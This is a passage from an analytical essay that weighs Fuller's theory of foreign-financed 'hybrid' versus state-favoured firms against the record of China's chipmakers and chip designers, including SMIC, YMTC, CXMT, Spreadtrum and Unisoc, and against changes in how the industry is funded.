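Shortly before these firms became important, Fuller used the theory to forecast the industry's development. In *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China’s Semiconductor Industry* (2019), he argued that only hybrids had delivered substantial technical advance, yet policy was lavishing money on state-owned firms and leaving less room for hybrids and private companies. He expected the industry to keep expanding, but with low financial returns, limited improvement in quality and "little prospect" of reaching the global frontier.

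The forecast has held up fairly well for processors and other logic chips, which are SMIC's main business. Ezell (2024), in *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, put Chinese firms about five years behind in making leading-edge logic chips in volume. SMIC improved its process again for Huawei's phone chips in late 2025, but still had not matched the 5-nanometre technology TSMC was using in 2020. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that other foundries use to print the finest patterns, so it has to expose some layers several times with older machines, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

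SMIC's finances have improved more than Fuller expected. Its fabs ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, in contrast to Huajing's empty plant. iFeng reports revenue of $3.19 billion, up by a third from a year earlier, and a profit attributable to shareholders of $428 million. SMIC was the world's second-largest dedicated foundry by 2025 sales, according to Wen Duo (2026) in *National Business Daily*.

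### YMTC and CXMT

YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. The state-backed group Tsinghua Unigroup, the Big Fund and Hubei province set up the company in Wuhan in 2016. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. The city of Hefei started CXMT with a private chip designer and agreed to supply four-fifths of the 18 billion yuan for its first project. In Fuller's terms, both companies are state-favoured domestic firms.

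Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, places YMTC at the global frontier in flash memory, which Fuller thought such firms were unlikely to reach. YMTC makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then bonds them together, so it can use the best process for each. In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 16.5 per cent of the world's flash memory, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by Kwon Seo-a (2026) in *iNews24*. It ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive products that companies buy for data centres.

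CXMT is smaller in its own market but has also advanced quickly. One of the first flagship phones to use LPDDR6, the newest standard for mobile DRAM, contains its memory, according to *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) in China Daily, a state-run newspaper. TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026) put CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue at 10 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while Chen's *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (2026) reports a figure of 7 per cent from Counterpoint. Either figure makes it a serious competitor in an industry that three companies have long dominated.

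The memory makers earn far more than SMIC. Hwang Se-woong (2026), also in *iNews24*, reports that YMTC's parent company earned 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, against 14.2 billion in all of 2025. Li (2026), in *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit as AI-driven DRAM shortages fuel earnings*, reports that CXMT expected a net profit of at least 131 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. SMIC made 7.3 billion over the same nine months.

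These profits do not show that the state spent its money efficiently. Demand from AI data centres had caused a worldwide shortage of memory, and YMTC's average selling price in the first quarter was 173 per cent above its 2025 average. DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026) points out that YMTC's profit in that quarter was larger than its combined net earnings in all earlier years. The investment had therefore earned little before the boom. A proper calculation would cover good and bad years for memory prices and include failed projects such as HSMC, a Wuhan foundry that collapsed without producing a chip.

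### Paper tigers and the cost of state investment

*Institutional Challenges for China's Chip Industry* (Harjani, 2024), a working paper from the RSIS institute in Singapore, extends Fuller's argument from firms to the institutions that fund them. It uses the idea of "fragmented authoritarianism", in which many Chinese agencies and local governments have to agree on a policy, and each bends it to its own interests when carrying it out. Harjani argues that too much money goes to paper tigers as a result.

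Harjani's figures suggest considerable waste. China's government invested $35.2 billion in chips in 2020, against $14 billion in Taiwan and $2 billion in South Korea. In 2021 China had 7 per cent of world chip sales, compared with South Korea's 21 per cent. The comparison is rough, as Harjani recognises, because state investment comes in bursts and China's industry is younger. The Big Fund raised 130 billion yuan in 2014 and another 200 billion in 2019, and such investment takes years to produce sales.

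The comparison between countries is less convincing. Harjani argues that China did badly because the state dominated its chip industry, but classifies Japan's industry as both state-dominated and successful. Japan may have done better because private firms were closely involved, in which case state domination alone is not the problem. YMTC and CXMT have since weakened the paper's premise that China has failed to develop advanced capabilities.

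Ho interprets the same fragmentation more favourably. Local governments compete to build their own chip industries, which wastes money on weak firms and pushes prices down. The survivors have to cut costs and improve, and the central government then backs the strongest. In Fuller's theory, the discipline comes from foreign investors instead. But Ho discusses the failures only briefly, and the survival of some firms does not show that the process was worth its cost.

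### Other explanations for the progress

Fuller (2023) attributes SMIC's 7-nanometre chip to foreign machines and, in *Tech War or Phony War?*, calls the chip "a direct result of loose licensing" by the American government. SMIC could not legally buy equipment for making chips at 10 nanometres and below for its advanced Shanghai fab, so it ordered machines in the name of its older fabs. Intermediaries, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought the spare parts. Chinese suppliers could not have replaced these machines, since they had less than 3 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2021.

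SMIC needed the foreign machines, but having them does not explain why it could use them well. TSMC buys from the same few Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers, and Huajing had foreign technology but still left its fab empty. Fuller's dissertation counted learning to use imported technology as upgrading. If SMIC was a success by that standard in 2002, it should be judged by the same standard in 2023.

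YMTC is harder to explain this way. Fuller notes that Washington was much stricter with YMTC than with SMIC or CXMT, and he expected China's progress in flash memory to stall if the restrictions held. Instead, YMTC's market share grew. According to Kwon, its method of bonding wafers helps it get more out of the equipment it already has.

Another explanation is that SMIC hired experienced staff from abroad. In August 2002 it had about 470 engineers from Taiwan, 150 returnees and 700 to 800 local engineers. It expected each veteran to train two newcomers. Liang Mong-song, who had developed advanced processes at TSMC and Samsung, became SMIC's joint chief executive in 2017 and led its work on 14 and 7 nanometres. This fits Fuller's account of returnees, except that he expected state-favoured firms to waste their talent, and SMIC apparently did not do so under state ownership.

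American export controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers at home. Huawei turned to SMIC after losing access to TSMC, and Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that Chinese customers provided 90.8 per cent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Fuller argued in 2021 that Chinese firms would have little reason to help develop local substitutes unless American sanctions covered much of the industry. He expected the sanctions to stay narrow, but Washington extended them to all advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022.

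Domestic demand helps to explain why SMIC's factories are full, but a protected market can also make a firm complacent. China's memory makers have less protection. Their chips are largely standard products, so a phone maker can compare CXMT's with Samsung's on price and performance. Global competition may therefore have imposed some of the discipline that their state investors did not.

### Can soft budgets supply patient capital?

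The volume of state money matters most for Fuller's theory because he treats easy money as a cause of failure. The opposing view is that a soft budget constraint can supply patient capital, money from investors who will wait many years for a return. Foreign venture capitalists want to sell their shares within a few years, but a memory maker may lose money for a decade before it can compete. On this view, the state funded CXMT and YMTC through losses that private investors would not have accepted.

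Other foundries provide some support for this. GlobalFoundries, an American company, and UMC, TSMC's Taiwanese rival, decided in 2018 to stop pursuing the most advanced nodes because the cost was too high, as firms under a hard budget constraint should. SMIC carried on, with state funds paying for most of its advanced factory, and reached 7 nanometres. Under a harder constraint, it might have been more profitable but had older technology.

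Fuller replies, reasonably, that patient funding differs from a soft budget constraint. A patient investor accepts early losses but stops paying if the firm is not learning, whereas under a soft constraint the money keeps coming regardless. Huahong NEC's engineers could not run their own process, yet officials still proposed to give the firm more money. But the two kinds of funding look alike while a firm is losing money. The best evidence that funding is patient rather than soft is that the state lets other firms fail, as it did with HSMC. YMTC and CXMT will be a further test when memory prices fall and their owners have to decide whether to cover new losses.

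## Chip design: foreign-financed start-ups and what replaced their funding

Chip designers do not need their own fab, so foreign venture capitalists can afford to fund them. Fuller compared the costs in *How to Revive Hong Kong's Integrated Circuit Design Industry*, written when 45 nanometres was the most advanced process. A fab for that process cost at least $5 billion, while designing a chip for it cost $20 million to $50 million. Banks are poorly suited to lending even the smaller sum because a design company's main asset is its staff and its products may fail.

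In the early 1990s, Hong Kong's chip designers were ahead of Taiwan's. Motorola's Hong Kong team led the design of a successful line of processors, and a local company, Valence, designed chips for Sony's PlayStation. But venture capitalists would not back technology companies in Hong Kong. Only three of the chip firms Fuller interviewed had received outside funding, all of it from wealthy individuals. Valence once had more than 100 designers and later kept only a small fraction of them. The industry declined partly for lack of finance, but also because few engineers returned from abroad and Motorola moved most of its design work to mainland China.

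### Fuller's comparison of design firms

Fuller's dissertation compares 50 firms that designed chips in mainland China. He counted a firm as upgrading if its engineers there did real design work instead of copying. He set a harder test for foreign-financed firms, which had to design for a 350-nanometre process or better, while 800 nanometres was enough for domestic firms. In borderline cases, he gave domestic firms the benefit of the doubt, but not foreign-financed ones.

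| Firm type | Firms studied | Firms that upgraded | Designers at those firms | Firms that mainly copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids | 26 | 21 | 1,204 | 2 |
| Multinationals | 5 | 2 | 108 | 0 |
| Domestic firms | 19 | 6 | 488 | 11 |

Firms copied another company's chip by enlarging photographs of it and reproducing the circuits. Fuller compares this to photocopying a book in a language one cannot read. The American chip industry complained of Chinese copies that included the original maker's part number and even the spare circuits it had reserved for future products. At one private firm with fewer than ten designers, the manager admitted to Fuller that copying was all it did. He knew this would not build a lasting business, but he could not afford anything else. A manager at a large state-owned telecom equipment company also admitted to copying. That company could have paid for design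 work, but its state-owned customers apparently did not care whose designs they bought.

Fuller mentions that Korean engineers once copied Texas Instruments chips by projecting the circuits onto a wall, and that their companies later invested heavily in research. He thought Chinese firms were less likely to move from copying to research, because copying taught them little about design and was getting harder as circuits became denser.

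Newave was the most successful returnee start-up in the dissertation. A Hong Konger, a Taiwanese and a mainland returnee founded it in Shanghai in 1997, when few people expected China to have a chip-design industry. Its engineers redesigned old telecom chips for a newer process, which made them smaller and cheaper. Combining analogue and digital circuits, as this work did, was a rare skill even in the United States. Newave's managers taught classes at Shanghai universities and recruited the best students. The American chipmaker IDT bought the company for $80 million in 2001.

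Multinationals could hire the same graduates but gave them less to do. One American company's Beijing office did very little design because headquarters would not send it the necessary data. A Japanese company let its Chinese staff adapt only older products. A chip designer cost about $300,000 a year in Silicon Valley in 2002 and $28,000 in Shanghai, but any foreign company could have used Shanghai for routine work, so cheap labour cannot fully explain what the hybrids did. Of the eleven other returnee start-ups Fuller studied, seven had no design team outside China.

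The state-favoured designers did badly. Huada had been central to the government's chip-design plans since 1986 but still depended on official orders almost twenty years later. BLX, which had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed server processors that cost more than Intel's latest and used older technology. Two computer makers with links to the academy bought the processors and sold servers containing them to state agencies.

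Arca is a more revealing case because its founders, like those of the hybrids, were experienced engineers returning from America. One venture investor, himself an electrical engineer, thought highly of the company and considered backing it, but lost interest when the founders began spending their time on speeches to officials in Beijing. Arca ended up relying on orders from local state enterprises. This suggests state patronage can spoil a capable team, although the founders may also have turned to the state because their processor could not compete.

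Fuller counted Arca as a domestic firm, despite its foreign registration, because it had state finance, and counted a Chinese-registered firm as a hybrid because it had foreign venture capital. Reversing both decisions would still leave the hybrids well ahead. His claim in *Networks and nations* (2010) that firms close to the state may even contribute "negatively" is weaker. In the dissertation, he reached a similar conclusion by subtracting copiers from firms that upgraded, which gives hybrids a score of 19 and domestic firms minus 5. This method assumes that one copying firm cancels out one real designer, which is hard to justify.

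Later evidence partly supports Fuller. Xu (2021), in *Experimenting with Entrepreneurship*, lists 17 Chinese chip designers that had reached $100 million in sales, excluding the design arms of larger companies. Fourteen had foreign investors, and returnees had founded 13. But Rockchip had neither. Local entrepreneurs founded it in 2001 to make chips for the audio repeaters that Chinese schoolchildren use to learn English. They used the profits to hire returnees and develop chips for tablets, and in 2017 Samsung chose Rockchip's processors for some of its cheaper laptops. On Fuller's theory, a domestic firm without state backing should have lacked the money to do this.

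Domestic firms also sold more than his results suggest. According to *Latest survey of Top fabless semiconductor* (2015), the number of Chinese companies among the world's 50 largest chip designers rose from one, Huawei's HiSilicon, in 2009 to nine in 2014. Only two of the nine, Spreadtrum and RDA, had begun as hybrids, and by then a state-owned group had bought Spreadtrum and agreed to buy RDA.

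### Spreadtrum from start-up to state ownership

Returnees with experience of Silicon Valley start-ups founded Spreadtrum in 2001. They registered it in the Cayman Islands, put its headquarters in Shanghai and raised money from foreign venture firms, including America's New Enterprise Associates. It designed baseband processors, the chips that encode and decode a mobile phone's signals. Fuller describes an unnamed company, probably Spreadtrum, with more than 300 engineers in Shanghai and 30 in America.

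Spreadtrum Communications developed its first chips within 15 months. Its *Form F-1* (2007), filed before its American share sale, reports that revenue rose from $2.4 million in 2003 to $107.1 million in 2006, the year of its first profit. Much of the early revenue came from circuit boards and modules that included other companies' parts. Spreadtrum's own chips brought in only 11 per cent of revenue in 2005, but 51 per cent in 2006. By May 2007 it owned seven Chinese patents outright and had applied for another 205. It listed on Nasdaq that June at $14 a share and raised $124.6 million, according to PE Hub's *Spreadtrum Prices IPO*.

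Spreadtrum had committed much of its money to TD-SCDMA, the Chinese standard for third-generation mobile networks. Xu recounts that it had a chip ready but could not sell it for several years, because officials disagreed about introducing the standard. The delay nearly ruined Spreadtrum, and some companies that had made the same bet went bankrupt. The government approved commercial use in 2009, which gave Spreadtrum much of its market and helped it recover. The company took 55 per cent of the TD-SCDMA market, according to Design & Reuse's *China Fabless*. Its total sales rose by 95 per cent in 2011, and VCPost (2013) gives its 2012 revenue as $720 million.

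In 2013 Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-controlled company in Tsinghua University's business group, made an unsolicited offer for Spreadtrum. It raised its bid from $28.50 to $31 a share, as Financier Worldwide's *Spreadtrum to be acquired by Chinese state owned Tsinghua* (2013) reports, and the two companies agreed in July on a price of about $1.78 billion. They completed the deal on 23 December, and their announcement, *Tsinghua Unigroup Completes Acquisition of Spreadtrum for US$31.00 per ADS* (2013), put its value at about $1.7 billion. Two state banks, China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, helped finance the acquisition, after which Spreadtrum left Nasdaq.

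Unigroup also bought RDA, for $910 million according to Shen's *Tsinghua Unigroup acquires Spreadtrum, RDA to compete with Qualcomm, MediaTek*. Returnees founded RDA in Shanghai in 2004 with money from the American investors Warburg Pincus and IDG, and it listed on Nasdaq in 2010. Unigroup combined RDA with Spreadtrum to form Unisoc.

Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, vowed to buy TSMC and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, according to *Reborn Unisplendour Files For Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Unigroup's acquisitions left it with debts it could not pay, and it defaulted on its bonds in late 2020. A reorganisation worth 60 billion yuan gave it new owners in July 2022. He Yupu (2026), in *China Securities Journal*, reports that no single shareholder controls its new parent company. Under Zhao, Unigroup fit Fuller's picture of a firm that easy credit had made careless. But the state did not protect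 it from default, so there was a limit to how soft its budget constraint was.

Unisoc survived its owner's collapse. In 2024 its revenue reached a record 14.5 billion yuan, and it supplied 14 per cent of the world's smartphone processors in the fourth quarter, behind three other companies, according to the Chinese telecom news site C114. It raised 6 billion yuan that year, and its shareholders include state investors from Beijing and Shanghai. In mid-2025 it began preparing to list in Shanghai while still trying to improve its profitability, as Liang reports in *China-backed IC designer Unisoc kicks off IPO process amid push for profitability*.

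Growth has been much slower since the takeover. Spreadtrum's revenue grew by about 37 per cent a year between 2006 and 2012. Unisoc's revenue in 2024 was about $2 billion, which is growth of only 9 per cent a year from Spreadtrum's 2012 figure, even though the 2024 figure includes RDA's business. State ownership may have held the company back, but large companies usually grow more slowly than small ones, and the smartphone boom was ending.

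### Did the chip hybrids fail?

Spreadtrum does not fit Tylecote's view that the chip hybrids succumbed because they made too little money. Its revenue had grown almost sevenfold in six years, and Unigroup bought it for more than twice its listing price. Newave also found a buyer. Of the 14 foreign-backed designers on Xu's list, only Spreadtrum and RDA had become part of a state group. But the list leaves out companies that failed, so it cannot show how common failure was.

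Tylecote is more convincing about returns. Venture capitalists told Xu that foreign investors lost interest in Chinese chip companies around 2010 because the internet offered much better profits. A chip designer with a successful product soon faced local imitators who drove down its price. If it tried something more advanced, it had to compete with foreign companies with far larger research budgets. One investor said chip companies rarely reached a value of $1 billion, while internet companies had plenty of chances to.

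Alibaba and Tencent also began with foreign venture capital. China restricted foreign investment in internet companies, so they used a legal structure that Ding (2023) explains in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive*. Foreigners invest in an offshore company, which controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of owning it. Protection from foreign rivals made these companies more profitable, as Tylecote argues, but foreign finance still mattered because they needed money before they had profits. Protection also helps explain why foreign investors preferred them to chip designers.

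The purchase of Spreadtrum points to a different weakness in the hybrid model. The model was commercially sound in Spreadtrum's case, but it could not ensure that the next owner would impose the same discipline. Venture capitalists eventually want to sell, and New Enterprise Associates was still a significant shareholder when Unigroup made its offer (Primack, 2013, *M&A and IPOs*). Whereas Newave's owners had sold to an American company that let it carry on much as before, Spreadtrum's sold to Unigroup, which had loans from two state banks. That credit allowed Unigroup to offer the foreign investors a good price, so no official had to expel them.

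### Why foreign money became scarcer

Fuller's model can last only as long as Beijing tolerates foreign finance. In chip design, Beijing at first sought it. A national policy of 2000 called for overseas venture capital and encouraged companies to raise money on foreign stock markets, and a 2004 catalogue listed chip design as an industry in which the government encouraged foreign investment. Spreadtrum's Shanghai subsidiary qualified for two years without income tax and three more at half the normal rate.

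Other rules made offshore companies harder to use. From November 2005 Chinese residents had to register with the foreign-exchange authorities before setting one up. From September 2006 foreign investors needed official approval to take over a Chinese company, as Spreadtrum Communications warned its investors. Since 2023 companies based in China have had to file with the Chinese securities regulator before listing abroad, even if registered offshore.

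Foreign investors had lost interest in chips well before the 2023 rule, though they still put money into other Chinese technology. China's venture market, domestic and foreign, grew from almost nothing in the 1990s to $38 billion in 2017, the second largest in the world. Ding notes that between 2014 and 2019 American venture investments in China increased most often in artificial intelligence. Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has barred American investors from financing Chinese designers of the most advanced chips and required them to report investments in other Chinese chip designers. A new start-up like Spreadtrum would therefore have trouble raising American money even if Beijing welcomed the investment.

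Chinese officials' distrust of hybrids mattered too. Ding argues that officials relied on these companies to meet their targets but never fully trusted them, and that state funds supported efforts to delist them from foreign stock exchanges. Alibaba's Jack Ma complained in 2015 that China treated his company as foreign while the American commerce secretary called it Chinese.

### State funds and Chinese stock markets

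As private investors lost interest in chips, the government turned to guidance funds, in which the state puts in part of the money and a professional manager raises the rest from other investors and chooses the companies. Xu describes an $80 million fund for chip designers that began in Shanghai in 2011. Central and local government supplied 35 per cent, and private investors, including Samsung, Micron and TSMC, provided most of the rest. Walden International, one of SMIC's original foreign backers, managed the fund. At least two of the companies the fund supported, Amlogic and GigaDevice, reached $100 million in annual revenue.

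This arrangement combined state money with the judgement of a foreign venture firm. Other state spending was less tied to the market. Two national programmes, one for processors and basic software and one for chipmaking equipment, spent almost 40 billion yuan between 2006 and 2010, but government agencies remained the main users of their products. In 2019 four of the leading listed designers received only about 400 million yuan in grants and subsidies between them. The founder of one successful design company told Xu that official help was "icing on the cake". Design companies received 17 per cent of the Big Fund's early investment, but about 70 per cent of venture capital for chips.

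Investors in Chinese chip designers came to sell their shares on Chinese stock markets instead of Nasdaq. The four designers on Xu's list that went public in America all did so by 2013. The other 13 listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen, or planned to. In 2019 the Shanghai exchange opened the STAR Market for technology companies, including some that were not yet profitable. At the end of June 2026 it approved a listing by InnoGrit, which designs controllers for storage devices, and accepted an application from XPHOR, which wanted to raise 2.43 billion yuan for chips that use light to carry data. The state-run Global Times reported both in *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026).

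SmartSens and UniIC show how mixed the funding of newer chip designers has become. Returnees founded SmartSens, which designs image sensors, in 2017. Its investors included Samsung's venture arm and Sequoia, but also the Big Fund, and it chose to list in Shanghai. UniIC, a memory designer in Xi'an, began in 2004 as part of a research centre owned by the German chipmaker Infineon. A Chinese company bought it after its next foreign owner went bankrupt in 2009, and Unigroup took it over in 2015. UniIC raised more than 550 million yuan from investors in 2025 and has applied to raise another 1.15 billion on the Beijing Stock Exchange, according to He. SmartSens still partly fits the hybrid model, while UniIC has moved from foreign to Chinese funding and still designs chips.

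### Can Chinese investors be as strict?

Domestic investors can also impose a hard budget constraint, though a Chinese start-up in 2001 could find few who did. Rockchip funded itself from sales of its first products instead of venture capital, so it would have run out of money if customers had stopped buying. The private investors in Walden's fund also had their own money to lose.

Domestic venture capital has been less willing to take early risks. A returnee who started a design company in the mid-2000s told Xu that Chinese private investors wanted mature companies close to a stock-market listing. Silicon Valley investors also turned him down, and a venture firm under local-government control provided the money. The STAR Market helps by giving early investors a way to sell, but it may also weaken their discipline. If the public will buy shares in almost any chip company because self-reliance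 is national policy, venture capitalists can profit from a weak company as long as they sell in time.

Besides imposing discipline, foreign investors brought knowledge of the global industry, advised founders and introduced them to suppliers and customers. Returnees and Chinese fund managers with experience abroad can now provide some of this help, so foreign money is easier to replace than when Spreadtrum began. While the industry is growing and new money is plentiful, it is harder to tell whether the new investors are as strict. The 6 billion yuan invested in Unisoc in 2024 could be a sensible investment in a company with rising sales, or another case of state shareholders supporting a business that does not yet earn enough.
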